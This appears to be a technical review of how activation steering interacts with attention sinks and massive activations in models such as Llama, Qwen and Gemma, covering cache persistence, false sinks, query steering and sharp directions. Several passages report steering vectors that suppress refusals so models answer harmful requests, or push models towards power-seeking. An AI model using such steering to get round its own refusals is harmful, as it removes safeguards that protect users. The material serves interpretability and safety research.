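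The sink should survive more of this than one would expect from the numbers. A value of 260 is still much larger than the combined length of the vector's other channels, which is about 30, so normalisation would produce nearly the same key as before. The first token would start to look ordinary only at a relative strength near 10, and by then the queries of other tokens would have stopped matching the sink. A vector that points partly against the trigger direction is more disruptive, because it can reduce the alignment to zero at a much lower strength.

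In the middle layers, a steering vector must be scaled up to change the direction of the sink token's activation much. The scaled vector may then last longer in the sink than v does in ordinary tokens, because later blocks dilute v in ordinary tokens but make only tiny updates to the sink compared with an addition of length 750.

Near the end of the model, a sink token whose hidden state has been turned by steering could trigger the step-down block too weakly. If that block also responds to the square of the alignment, a scaled vector with a relative strength of 0.5 would reduce its output by a fifth, leaving about 260 of a massive value of 1,300 uncancelled. This probably does little harm to generation, because the leftover value affects the prediction of the second token, which is already in the prompt, and few later blocks can pass it on to other tokens. In Llama 2 7B, only one attention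 block follows the step-down block, and in Llama 3 8B, the step-down block is the last block.

These predictions do not seem to have been tested directly. Gao and colleagues steered at layers well after those where massive activations normally appear, as did Aparin and Gaintseva. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did steer early layers, but measured outputs rather than sinks. If Zhu and colleagues' edit to BOS did stop massive activations from forming, then disturbing the first token early is not necessarily disastrous.

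Qwen3 8B would suit a direct test because six layers come before its step-up block. An experimenter could steer only the first token, one layer at a time, and record the massive channels and the sink's key.

### Why damage from the prompt lasts

A model's key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. For each new token, the model adds one key and value per head and reads the rest from the cache. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that the stored entries never pass through the network again.

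Steering the output of layer 15 while the model processes the prompt therefore changes the stored keys and values from layer 16 upwards. They stay changed even if steering is switched off before the first new token, until the model processes the prompt again without steering. If a scaled vector has changed the direction of the sink token's hidden state, every sink head in those layers will use the altered key and value at each step of the answer. Services often reuse the cache of a shared system prompt, and if that cache was computed with steering, every conversation that starts from it would have the same altered sink.

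Belitsky and colleagues edited the stored keys and values of one token at the end of the prompt, once, and then let the model generate normally. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent, while ordinary activation steering left it at 74.2. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the edit lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent. The researchers argue that a cache edit is more stable because the effects of activation steering at every step build up over layers and tokens. A sink receives far more attention than most tokens, so an edit there could have a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful.

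Steering only generated tokens avoids the problem, because the prompt's sink stays clean in the cache. *VERS* (2026) steers only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, and only after a delay, which was 256 tokens in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It adds a vector with the same norm as the token's own (a relative strength of 1), so any steered line break that carried massive activations would receive a very large vector.

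*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports results for Qwen3 8B in 20-turn conversations with a persistent cache. With per-token scaling and an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the share of fluent replies fell from 65 to 13 per cent as the model began to repeat itself in loops. With a vector filtered to remove unrelated topics and styles, the share fell only from 98 to 83 per cent. The code scaled both vectors in the same way and the paper mentions no exception for the first token, so steering the sink is not enough by itself to cause the collapse. However, the strengths selected for the two vectors may have differed, and a model that reads its own repetitions tends to continue them even with an undisturbed sink. Replacing the sink's cached keys and values with unsteered ones partway through a conversation would show how much of the decline they cause.

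## Can an added vector create false sinks?

Besides weakening the real sink, a steering vector might create a false sink, an ordinary token that behaves like the real one. A vector added before the step-up block could turn ordinary tokens towards the trigger direction, and the block would then write massive activations into them. A vector added after the block could create a false sink only if the vector itself had large values in the massive channels.

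No published experiment seems to have created a false sink by adding a vector. Researchers have created sinks in other ways, such as moving the BOS token, forcing a token to attend to itself, and repeating a word. Any conclusions about steering drawn from these results are inferences.

### Triggering the step-up block

Suppose an ordinary token has almost no alignment with the trigger direction, and the steering vector v has a cosine of ρ with it. If the token and v are at right angles, steering gives the token a cosine of ρ sin(t) with the trigger direction, where t is again the angle that the token turns. The step-up block then writes

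λ_k · d · ρ² · sin²(t)

into massive channel k. For an unrelated vector, ρ² is tiny, so the block does nothing unusual however strong the steering is.

However, a modest alignment could be enough to create a false sink. If ρ is a third of the first token's cosine with the trigger direction, the block can write massive activations up to a ninth as large as the first token's, or about 290 where the first token has 2,600. An activation of that size produces almost exactly the sink's key, as with the weakened first token considered earlier.

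Mao and colleagues showed that a step-up block can produce massive activations without a meaningful input. They fed random vectors directly into the step-up block of Llama 3.2 1B. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest value into channel 894, the gating channel, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742. Drawing the random vectors from distributions with more extreme values raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

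A steering vector would need an unusually large entry in the gating channel to do the same. In one five-token example, the first token's value in that channel was 8.8 after normalisation, while the other tokens' values were between −0.8 and 1.0. If the learned RMSNorm weights were all 1, a vector at right angles to an ordinary token, with a relative strength of 1, would need an entry equal to 27 per cent of its length to raise the channel to 8.8. That is about 12 times the typical share, so it is unlikely to happen by chance.

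Mao and colleagues also measured attention, but they changed the gating channel only at the first token. In the next layer, the share of attention going to that token fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when they set the channel below −7.5. It stayed near 0.89 for all values from −2.5 upwards, including those that ordinary tokens have. Other channels must therefore help set the first token apart, and a high value in the gating channel may not be enough to turn an ordinary token into a sink.

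People usually steer in the middle layers, after the step-up block has run. In Llama models this should prevent a vector from triggering massive activations in ordinary tokens, but many Qwen models have another block in the middle layers that can create sinks. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran eleven model families on reasoning texts about competition mathematics. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, some tokens looked ordinary until a feed-forward block at layer 22 of 48 turned their vectors towards the BOS token's direction and made them much longer. These were mostly tokens with little meaning, such as digits and line breaks. Qwen3 8B has a similar block at layer 16 of 36, but the Llama models tested had none.

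Wong and colleagues took the block's inputs at 250 of these tokens and extracted the main directions in which they varied. They then fed each direction into the block by itself, and several orthogonal directions produced the same sink direction. A large steering vector that overlapped with any of them might therefore create false sinks, even if added at a typical steering layer.

These sinks vary in strength. Wong and colleagues found that tokens received more attention when the block's output vector had a larger norm, and that they remained sinks for 2 to 22 layers. The number of sinks also varied greatly between models. On the same 30 texts, Qwen3 8B had 134 and Qwen3 14B had 7,662, so ordinary tokens in the larger model may need a smaller push to become sinks.

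### Adding the massive values directly

After the step-up block, a steering vector in a Llama model has to supply the massive values itself. Let f be the cosine between v and the sink token's residual-stream vector, which consists almost entirely of massive channels. Take the earlier example of 100 tokens with a logit gap of 8, and steer just one ordinary token. If the rest of v adds nothing to its score, the token's key now scores

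8 f sin(t)

points above the other ordinary keys. With f = 0.5 and a relative strength of 1, this is 2.8 points, and the token receives only 0.5 per cent of the attention. Even with f = 1 it receives 9 per cent at a relative strength of 1, and 48 per cent at 10. So a vector creates a strong false sink in this way only if it consists mostly of massive channels. Triggering a feed-forward block takes a much smaller overlap because the block amplifies it.

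*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (Kim, Yeom et al., 2025) describes an earlier method that moves massive activations in vision transformers, the largest values in outlier-prone channels, into an extra token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this token becomes a new sink and absorbs the excess attention. That suggests the massive values are enough to attract attention, at least in these models. However, the extra token had no content of its own, unlike a steered word.

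### One false sink or many

A single false sink takes attention from the real sink. If every token becomes a false sink, all the keys are the same, so none attracts more attention than the others. The next table shows this for the 100-token example, assuming every false sink has exactly the real sink's key.

| False sinks | Attention to each sink | Attention to all sinks together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
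| 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Steering usually adds the same vector to every token, so if it creates false sinks, it will probably create many. Tokens whose activations are already closer to the trigger direction, such as full stops, should become sinks first. As the steering strength increases, a few false sinks could share the attention at first, and then attention could spread evenly across the tokens.

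Moving the BOS token shows that two sinks can share attention. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* moved BOS to position 16 in Llama 2 7B. The share of heads that gave that position more than 30 per cent of their attention rose from almost zero to 76 per cent, while 92 per cent still gave that much to the first position, so at least 68 per cent of heads attended heavily to both. In Mistral 7B, the moved BOS mostly replaced the old sink. Only 17 per cent of heads attended heavily to the first position, compared with 64 per cent for position 16.

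The same researchers also turned ordinary tokens into sinks. They removed BOS and forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token always does. The share of heads with a sink there rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent in Llama 2 7B and from 0 to 51 per cent in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral 7B. Forcing self-attention in just three early layers produced at least 90 per cent of the effect, while doing so in middle or late layers produced almost none. Adding a steering vector could have the same effect only if it was done in the first few layers and made a token attend mainly to itself.

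If a text consists of one token repeated from the start, with no BOS, every token looks like a sink. All the tokens have the same value vector, so attention returns that vector whatever the weights are, and every token goes through the same computation as the first. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that, in models such as Llama, all the tokens end up with the same residual-stream vector and all have massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, between 92 and 99 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token on ordinary text, but none did on repeated tokens. In GPT-2 XL the share fell only from 77 to 62 per cent, presumably because of GPT-2's position vectors.

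*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* varied the number of sinks by inserting one different token into the repeated text. Tokens after the inserted one attend to a mixture of values and lose their massive activations, while tokens before it keep theirs. The table gives the share of heads in which the first token received more than 30 per cent of the attention, and the share in which it received more than 50 per cent.

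| Sink-like tokens at the start | Llama 2 7B, over 30% | Llama 2 7B, over 50% | Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% | Llama 3.2 3B, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 68% | 8% | 69% | 2% |
| All 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When there were two sinks, the first token usually received more than 30 per cent of a head's attention but rarely more than half, as expected if the sinks split the attention about equally.

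Attention could spread evenly because of false sinks or, as discussed earlier, because ordinary tokens stop matching the sink. These two cases should affect a model differently. If every token became a sink with a short value vector, heads would output almost nothing and tokens could hardly exchange information. When ordinary tokens stop matching the sink, heads output a long vector that comes mostly from v. The entropy of the attention weights would be high in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the massive channels of ordinary tokens.

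High attention to a token does not prove that it is a false sink. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found tokens in Llama 2 13B that attracted steady attention from many later tokens, although their residual-stream vectors had a cosine similarity near zero with that of BOS.

### Repetition inside an ordinary prompt

False sinks can also form later in a prompt that begins normally. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines why models asked to repeat one word many times eventually produce unrelated text. As the word repeats, the beginning of the prompt receives a smaller share of attention in the early layers. The repeated token's vector approaches the one it would have as the only token, and it develops massive activations. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000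 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words, such as "dust" in Llama 2, never triggered the effect.

The massive activations of repeated tokens come from the same part of the model as those of BOS. Yona and colleagues traced them to neurons 7890 and 10411 in the second feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B. A neuron here is one entry in the block's internal list of numbers. Mao and colleagues later identified the same two neurons by a different method. Setting the responsible neurons to zero shortened the vectors of both BOS and the repeated tokens.

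Yona and colleagues then held one of these neurons at a normal value for every token after the first, which left the real sink in place. In their examples, the edited model continued repeating the word correctly. Across three models, scores on five benchmarks changed by −1.8 to +1.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that false sinks caused the failure, although Yona and colleagues only gave examples of the repair and didn't measure how often it worked.

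A steered model that repeats itself could eventually create false sinks in the same way. But this would take hundreds of repetitions of a single token, so it can't explain why short answers break down. The symptoms also differ, since oversteered models typically repeat themselves when they shouldn't, whereas models with false sinks stopped repeating too soon.

### How a steering vector can pick up massive channels

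A difference-of-means vector can contain massive channels unrelated to the concept. The risk is greatest when someone averages the residual stream over all tokens, including the first. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,500 in a massive channel and all other tokens have values near zero there. The first token then adds 5 to the mean of a 300-token text and 7.5 to the mean of a 200-token text. If the texts with the concept have 200 tokens and those without it have 300, the steering vector has a value of 2.5 in that channel because of the difference in length alone.

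That entry is much larger than a typical one, which is about 0.08 if the rest of the steering vector has a length of 5 spread evenly over 4,096 channels. In Llama 2 7B, the other massive channel would contribute about 1.5, giving the two together a length of 2.9. The cosine f between the steering vector and the sink's vector would then be about 0.5.

This is too little to make one steered token a strong false sink, but steering all ordinary tokens with the vector would weaken the real sink. Each of their keys would contain part of the sink's key, which would reduce the sink's advantage by 8f sin(t) cos(t). In the earlier example with g = 0 and no match between v's query and key, the sink mass at a relative strength of 1 would be 0.28 instead of 0.74. If the texts with the concept were the longer ones, the contamination would have the opposite sign and the sink mass would be 0.96. A difference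 in text length could therefore make steering towards a trait affect attention differently from steering away from it.

Contamination might also do damage near the end of the model, where the step-down block cancels the massive activations. If this block's output scales with the square of a token's alignment with the sink's direction, a contaminated vector with f = 0.5 and a relative strength of 1 would trigger an eighth of the block's usual output. In Llama 2 7B, the block would then add about −325 to a massive channel of every steered token, even though these tokens have almost nothing there to cancel. Steering in the middle layers would usually have a smaller effect, because the relative strength falls with depth.

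Chance differences in length matter much less than systematic ones. If both sets contain 500 texts with lengths spread evenly between 200 and 300 tokens, the leftover difference is typically about 0.05, no larger than an ordinary entry. But systematic differences are easy to introduce, for instance when one set of texts is meant to be detailed and the other brief.

How exposed a vector is depends on the tokens used to make it:

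- *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several common methods that read only the last token of each prompt, which avoids the first token. A last token that is a full stop or line break can still have massive activations. If one pair in a hundred had a massive value of 800 on one side only, it would add 8 to the average difference.
- *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that vectors averaged over prompt and answer steered better than those averaged over the answer alone. Including the prompt normally includes the first token, so the more effective vectors are also the more exposed, unless the code skips that token.
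- *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared a model with its fine-tuned version on identical prompts. Both sides have the same length, so the massive activations cancel unless fine-tuning changed them. A change of 1 per cent in a value of 1,500 would leave 0.15 after averaging over 100 tokens.

Using texts of equal length or leaving out the first token removes the contamination caused by length. Neither step fully removes the effect of full stops and line breaks that have massive activations, so leaving out every token with massive activations is safer. Vectors made from layers before the step-up block have little of this problem.

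No published work seems to measure how much of a steering vector lies in massive channels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* comes closest. It planted an unrelated topic in the data and measured how closely the resulting vectors aligned with it. That test shows how to look for unwanted content, but it didn't examine massive channels.

Translating a steering vector into vocabulary is a common way to inspect it, but this could easily miss contamination from massive activations. Cancedda found that the large vector written into the BOS token in Llama 2 13B lies almost entirely in directions that have very little effect on the output vocabulary. Reading the massive channels directly is more reliable. In Llama 2 7B, if the steering vector's entries in channels 1415 and 2533 were far above average and in the same ratio as at the sink (about 1.7 to 1), that would be strong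 evidence that the vector had picked up massive activations.

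## Does strong steering fail because attention fails?

A large steering vector can draw attention away from the sink, hold it there or create false sinks, but this doesn't prove that the change in attention ruins the text. The vector also changes the values that heads pass on, the input to every later feed-forward block, and the final vector used to make a prediction. The best evidence that attention is the cause comes from experiments that alter only the queries or the attention scores, while most of the evidence against it comes from residual-stream steering at ordinary strengths. Nobody seems to have repaired the attention of a strongly steered model and measured how much of its ability returned.

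### Steering only the queries

Luo and colleagues argue that query steering, which adds a vector u to a head's queries with strength λ, damages a model by moving attention away from the tokens it relies on. By the formula given earlier, tokens whose keys point along u gain attention and the others lose it.

To find out which tokens lose attention, they defined a head's focus set as the fewest tokens that together hold 80 per cent of its attention when the model is not steered. All other tokens form the tail. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards power-seeking at λ = 4 and compared the focus set's share of attention before and after, for each head at each generated token. That share fell by at least 0.10 in 31 per cent of cases and by at least 0.25 in 10 per cent.

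The steered model also overlooked facts in its prompt. One maths problem stated that a pizza delivery cost $15, and the model replied that it couldn't solve the problem without knowing the cost. On 100 problems, steering at λ = 5 lowered accuracy from 75 to 53 per cent and raised the share of answers that wrongly described information as missing from zero to 11 per cent.

A model should fail in this way when its heads no longer attend to the right tokens. But queries affect the rest of the model only through attention, so any damage from steering them must begin there. The experiment therefore can't show that attention is the weak point when someone steers the residual stream, but it can show which changes in attention cause the damage. Luo and colleagues tested this by removing those changes.

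### Removing the harmful part of the vector

Query steering works only by changing attention, so preventing every change in attention would also prevent the steering. Luo and colleagues removed from u the directions in which a head's keys vary most, and most of the steering effect had disappeared by the time these directions covered 20 per cent of the keys' variance.

Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the parts of u that move attention from the focus set to the tail:

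1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts, such as maths problems, instructions and long reading passages, and record which tokens are in each head's focus set and tail.
2. Subtract the keys of tail tokens from the keys of focus tokens, and compute the matrix Σ, the average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ over focus tokens a and tail tokens b. The average squared change that steering makes to the score gap between focus and tail is then λ² · uᵀΣu / d, where d is the number of channels in a key.
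3. Take the eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues, as few as are needed to cover 90 per cent of the total, and subtract the part of u that lies along them.
4. Rank the heads by uᵀΣu / |u|², which measures how strongly a vector of fixed length would disturb each one. Use the corrected vector in the top 20 per cent of heads and the original u in the rest.

The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of general ability. For each method, the researchers chose the steering strength that produced the most of the target behaviour, regardless of its effect on other abilities.

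| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| Queries | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| Queries, with SKOP | 55.5 | 50.0 |
| Residual stream | 20.3 | 21.7 |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP makes the loss of general ability 5 to 7 times smaller and keeps over 95 per cent of the steering effect. By the averages in the table, the loss is about 8 times smaller in Llama and 4.6 times smaller in Gemma. Residual-stream steering did slightly more damage than query steering, but we can't tell from the table how much of that damage passed through attention. Luo and colleagues leave residual-stream steering to future work because it changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs all at once.

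SKOP does more than weaken the vector. In a separate test of Llama's ability on two of the benchmarks, the model scored 72.9 without steering and 62.6 with SKOP. It scored 36.4 with a vector that was only shortened, to the same length and in the same heads, and the steering effect was nearly the same.

The researchers also split the vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered only the most vulnerable 20 per cent of heads with each part. The next table gives the scores for truthfulness (the target behaviour) and general ability, and how often the focus set's share of attention fell by at least 0.10.

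| Vector added | Truthfulness | General ability | Focus set loses 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The model lost more ability when focus sets lost attention more often. The kept part of the vector produced 88 per cent of the whole vector's gain in truthfulness but only 21 per cent of its damage. A single vector's benefit and damage can therefore come from different changes, even within the same heads.

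### Is the sink what loses attention?

A focus set can contain the sink, tokens with useful content, or both. Barbero and colleagues found that 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give BOS at least 80 per cent of their attention. In those heads the focus set is BOS alone, so any attention it loses comes from the sink. In a head that gives BOS 50 per cent and three content tokens 10 per cent each, the focus set has four members, and the loss could come from any of them. BOS could also lose most of its attention to the three content tokens without changing the focus set's total share.

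An attention head that stops attending to its sink outputs a mixture of information from the text when it should output almost nothing. If it instead stops attending to content tokens, it no longer retrieves information the model needs. The model's false claims that information is missing look more like this second failure.

Two results suggest that sinks are also involved, though nobody has checked. The first is that SKOP works with very different calibration prompts. With prompts from only one area, such as maths or reading comprehension, Llama's average ability score was between 42.7 and 52.4, compared with 26.6 for ordinary query steering. A sink's key is nearly the same in every prompt, so any calibration set would show how it differs from ordinary keys.

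The other is that a few directions account for most of the damage. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, steering reduced average ability from 57.0 to 12.6, and removing two directions per corrected head brought it back to 43.6. Sun and colleagues found that a sink's key usually occupies one or two dimensions of a head, although they measured this in other models. Other stable features of the keys could also explain both results. Reporting the attention lost by BOS separately from the attention lost by the rest of the focus set would settle which explanation is right.

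Query steering also does more damage in long texts. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to put its answers in quotation marks and asked it to find a fact hidden in a text. The steered model found the fact 99.5 per cent of the time at 1,000 tokens, but only 72.6 per cent of the time at 16,000. At that longer length, the rate was 88.2 per cent with SKOP and 97.8 per cent without steering. The earlier calculation predicts that a sink is easier to dislodge when more tokens compete with it, but the same is true of a content token, so this result fits either explanation.

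### Draining the sink on purpose

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured the sink's losses separately in Ultravox, a model that accepts audio and whose language part is an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Das played it recordings of six people speaking in turn and asked it to describe what one of them talked about. Without help, Ultravox and two similar models described the right speaker's topic in only 6 to 16 per cent of trials.

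Das then changed the attention scores directly in 100 of the model's 1,024 heads, adding a number B to the scores of the chosen speaker's tokens and subtracting B from those of the other speakers' tokens. With B = 5, the model described the chosen speaker in 98.7 per cent of trials.

At B = 2, the chosen speaker gained 82 per cent of its extra attention from the other speakers, as Das intended. At B = 5, only 17 per cent came from them, while 42 per cent came from the prompt text and 41 per cent from the sink. At B = 10,000, the sink's share was 56 per cent.

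Suppose, for example, that a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the sink, 8 per cent to the prompt text and 2 per cent to each speaker. At B = 2, about 71 per cent of the chosen speaker's gain comes from the other speakers and 26 per cent from the sink. At B = 5, the other speakers have lost almost all their attention, and the sink supplies 79 per cent of the gain. The sink's share of attention falls from 80 to 21 per cent, although its score is unchanged. Any strong push towards particular tokens will eventually take attention from the sink, because the sink holds so much of it.

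The focus sets in Das's experiment lost attention far more often than those of Luo and colleagues. At B = 5, their share of attention fell by at least a tenth in 75.8 per cent of cases, yet the model carried out its task almost perfectly. A model can evidently lose a lot of sink attention in a tenth of its heads and still produce usable output.

This is limited evidence that a large loss of sink mass is not always ruinous. Das scored only whether the description shared enough words with the right speaker's transcript, which would have missed damage to other abilities. A vector in the residual stream also reaches every later head, not just a hundred chosen for being good at this task.

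The choice of heads mattered greatly. When Das applied the same kind of bias to a different hundred heads, an automatic judge could not match the description to any speaker in 69.7 per cent of trials, compared with 40.0 per cent for the unmodified model. The two groups shared only four heads and were about 17 layers apart. Averages over all heads could therefore hide the most harmful losses.

### Steering that hardly uses attention

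The main evidence against blaming attention is the earlier result that refusal steering lost little of its effect when Cheng and colleagues froze every attention pattern. For each new token, they ran the model without steering, stored its attention weights at every layer, and made the steered model use them.

Success here means the share of harmful requests the model answered when steered away from refusing, and the share of harmless requests it refused when steered the other way. With frozen attention, Gemma 2 2B answered 74 per cent of harmful requests instead of 80, Llama 3.2 3B answered 70 per cent instead of 85, and Qwen 3 8B answered 70 per cent instead of 83. The next table compares freezing attention with other ways of blocking the vector, averaged over the three models and both directions.

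| What the researchers blocked | Steering effect lost |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to values | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45% |

The vector therefore acted mainly on what the heads passed on and on the feed-forward blocks, and much less on where the heads looked.

Vectors produced by training can have the same property. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* describes vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve a model's accuracy on maths problems. One was added to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-Math-7B just before the last layer. Adding it after that layer's attention block instead preserved more than half of the accuracy gain, so that part can't have depended on attention. Adding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference, but adding it to one head's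 values supplied the rest of the gain.

The result was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where skipping the attention block preserved about 70 per cent of the gain and no single head accounted for the rest. But in both models, a vector trained to work after the attention block did as well as the one added before it.

These vectors had little opportunity to disturb attention because only one attention block came after them. Training would also have worked against any vector that disrupted attention enough to reduce the number of correct answers.

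Some useful steering does depend on attention. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied stories in which something moves while a character isn't watching, and the model has to say where the character will look for it. In Qwen2.5 14B, they identified 26 heads in layers 42 to 46 that fetch the answer from the story. Just before those layers, they added a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream, contrasting stories in which the character's belief was out of date with stories in which it was correct. This shifted the heads' attention from the object's current location to its old one, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect.

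They then reset the queries of these heads to their unsteered values, and the model's preferences moved back towards its original answers. When they copied the steered queries into an otherwise unsteered model, its preferences shifted in the same direction as under steering, but less. So the changed queries caused part of the effect. Cheng and colleagues may have found such a small role for attention because refusing a request, unlike this task, doesn't require the model to look up a particular word.

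### Useful steering and excessive steering

None of these results for residual-stream vectors explains why too much steering breaks a model. Cheng and colleagues used their vector at its natural length and, as noted earlier, their test could miss damage to other abilities. That is a real possibility because, in the query-steering experiments, the part of the split vector that caused most of the damage contributed little to the target behaviour.

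Steering strength also matters, because in the earlier example the sink can keep most of its attention at a relative strength of 0.5 but almost none at 10. Disrupted attention could therefore be unimportant at the strengths people normally use and become important at much higher ones.

Torop and colleagues could steer queries much more strongly than values before the text broke down. This also suggests that attention failure is not the cause, although they added their vectors after normalisation.

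In *Steering the Language Axis*, repetition got worse when the vector was added to later layers. Fewer attention blocks follow those layers, so the vector should damage attention less. However, this comparison is confounded because the model also has fewer layers left to dilute or correct the vector.

Models can fail even when their attention sinks are intact, as GPT-2 and Pythia did when Li clamped their massive-activation channels. But a steering vector may do several kinds of damage at once.

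### Sharp directions

Much of the damage may come from a small part of the steering vector to which the model is unusually sensitive. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for this part using a loss L(v). The loss is low when steering with v makes the model likely to begin its answer with a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then estimated the matrix

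H = second derivatives of L with respect to v

which describes how the slope of the loss changes as v changes. The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, are the sharp directions. A small change to v along one of them can alter the output a great deal, often in different ways for different prompts.

The researchers tested three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on four behaviours, using three layers for each behaviour in each model, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, the part of an ordinary difference-of-means vector that lay in the 15 sharpest directions held only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53 to 100 per cent of prompts.

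The reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. Before steering with the sharp part, the researchers made it roughly 4 to 10 times longer than it had been inside the original vector. Random vectors also produced reversals on 60 to 86 per cent of prompts in most conditions. And the measure counts a reversal whenever the unwanted word is more likely than the wanted one, so if the unwanted word was already more likely without steering, the prompt could count as reversed even if steering changed nothing.

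Removing the sharp part gives better evidence because it leaves the rest of the vector at its normal length. The cleaned vector has a cosine of more than 0.974 with the original, but it worked better in all 25 settings where Azizi and colleagues had models write free text. In one test, Llama refused 62 per cent of harmful requests without steering. A vector meant to increase refusals reduced this to between 24 and 52 per cent, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 74 and 76 per cent.

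They also measured how far steering moved Llama's next-token probabilities at α = 3, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The original vector produced a divergence of about 19 nats. A completely certain prediction diverges from an even spread over Llama 3's whole vocabulary by 11.8 nats, so the steered and unsteered predictions must have had very little in common. Removing the sharp part, which made up 2.6 per cent of the vector's squared length, reduced the divergence by a factor of 3 to 4.

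This measures residual-stream steering directly at a damaging strength, which the attention experiments don't do. But it doesn't identify which component fails, because H reflects everything that happens after the steering layer, including attention, values and feed-forward blocks. A direction might be sharp because it turns queries away from the sink. Sharpness is therefore an alternative to the attention explanation only if sharp directions do their damage without changing attention, and nobody seems to have tested that.

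No one seems to have compared sharp directions with massive channels either, though there is reason to expect some overlap. If the step-down block responds to the square of a token's alignment with its trigger direction, its output curves most steeply along that direction. A steering vector with a component along it could, as calculated earlier, activate the block in ordinary tokens. How sharp this direction is would depend on how much the resulting values affect the model's output.

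Azizi and colleagues compared two sets of directions for the sentiment vector at layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B: the 15 sharpest directions and the 15 in which the model's activations vary most on ordinary text. The average cosine was 0.077, about what random directions would give. If the text sample included first tokens, their massive activations would dominate the variance, so the sink's direction would be one of the 15 highest-variance directions. A single shared direction would have raised the average to about 0.12, so in that case the sink's direction was probably not among the sharpest. If the sample left out first tokens, we can infer little about massive channels from the comparison.

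An easy, direct check would be to add up the squares of each sharp direction's entries in the massive channels and see whether the total is far above the share expected by chance. The refusal vector for Qwen2.5 7B would be a good place to start, because removing only the sharpest direction raised refusals from 44 to 90 per cent.

### The restoration test

To settle the question, researchers could steer a model strongly enough to damage it, restore its original attention, and measure how much of its ability returns. Most of the technique already exists. Cheng and colleagues restored complete attention patterns, but in models that still worked. Sahin and colleagues restored the queries of selected heads, at a steering strength they chose partly to keep the output stable.

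The model should process a fixed text, so that the steered and unsteered runs see the same tokens. If the steered model wrote its own text, the unsteered run would have to read whatever garbled words came out, and its attention patterns would no longer show what healthy attention looks like. Ability can then be measured by the loss on the next token:

share recovered = (steered loss − restored loss) / (steered loss − unsteered loss)

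One version of the test would restore every attention weight at every layer after the steering layer. Another would restore only the sink mass. Let S be the sink mass under steering, S₀ the sink mass without it, and a_j the steered weight on another token j. The restored weights are

weight on the sink = S₀

weight on token j = a_j · (1 − S₀) / (1 − S)

This gives the sink its usual share of attention but leaves the rest divided among the other tokens as it was under steering. The opposite version would keep the sink's share under steering and restore the original proportions among the other tokens.

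| Main cause of the damage | All weights restored | Only sink mass restored | Only other proportions restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads lose their sink | Most ability returns | Most returns | Little returns |
| Heads attend to the wrong content | Most returns | Little returns | Most returns |
| Values, feed-forward blocks or the vector itself | Little returns | Little returns | Little returns |

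In the earlier example, with a fixed-length vector, a relative strength of 1 and g = 0, the sink mass is 0.74, and the head writes v's value into each token at 0.20 times the length of an ordinary value. Restoring the sink mass to 0.97 reduces this length to about 0.04. At a relative strength of 10, the same restoration reduces it from 0.98 to 0.22. But v stays in the residual stream, and the feed-forward blocks still receive it as input, so even a perfect repair of attention might leave much of the damage.

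The steering has to be strong enough to do substantial damage, but not so strong that restoring attention can't help. At very high strengths, the limit theorem guarantees that the output hardly depends on the prompt, whether or not attention is restored. Testing several relative strengths between about 0.5 and 10 would show whether attention matters more as steering gets stronger.

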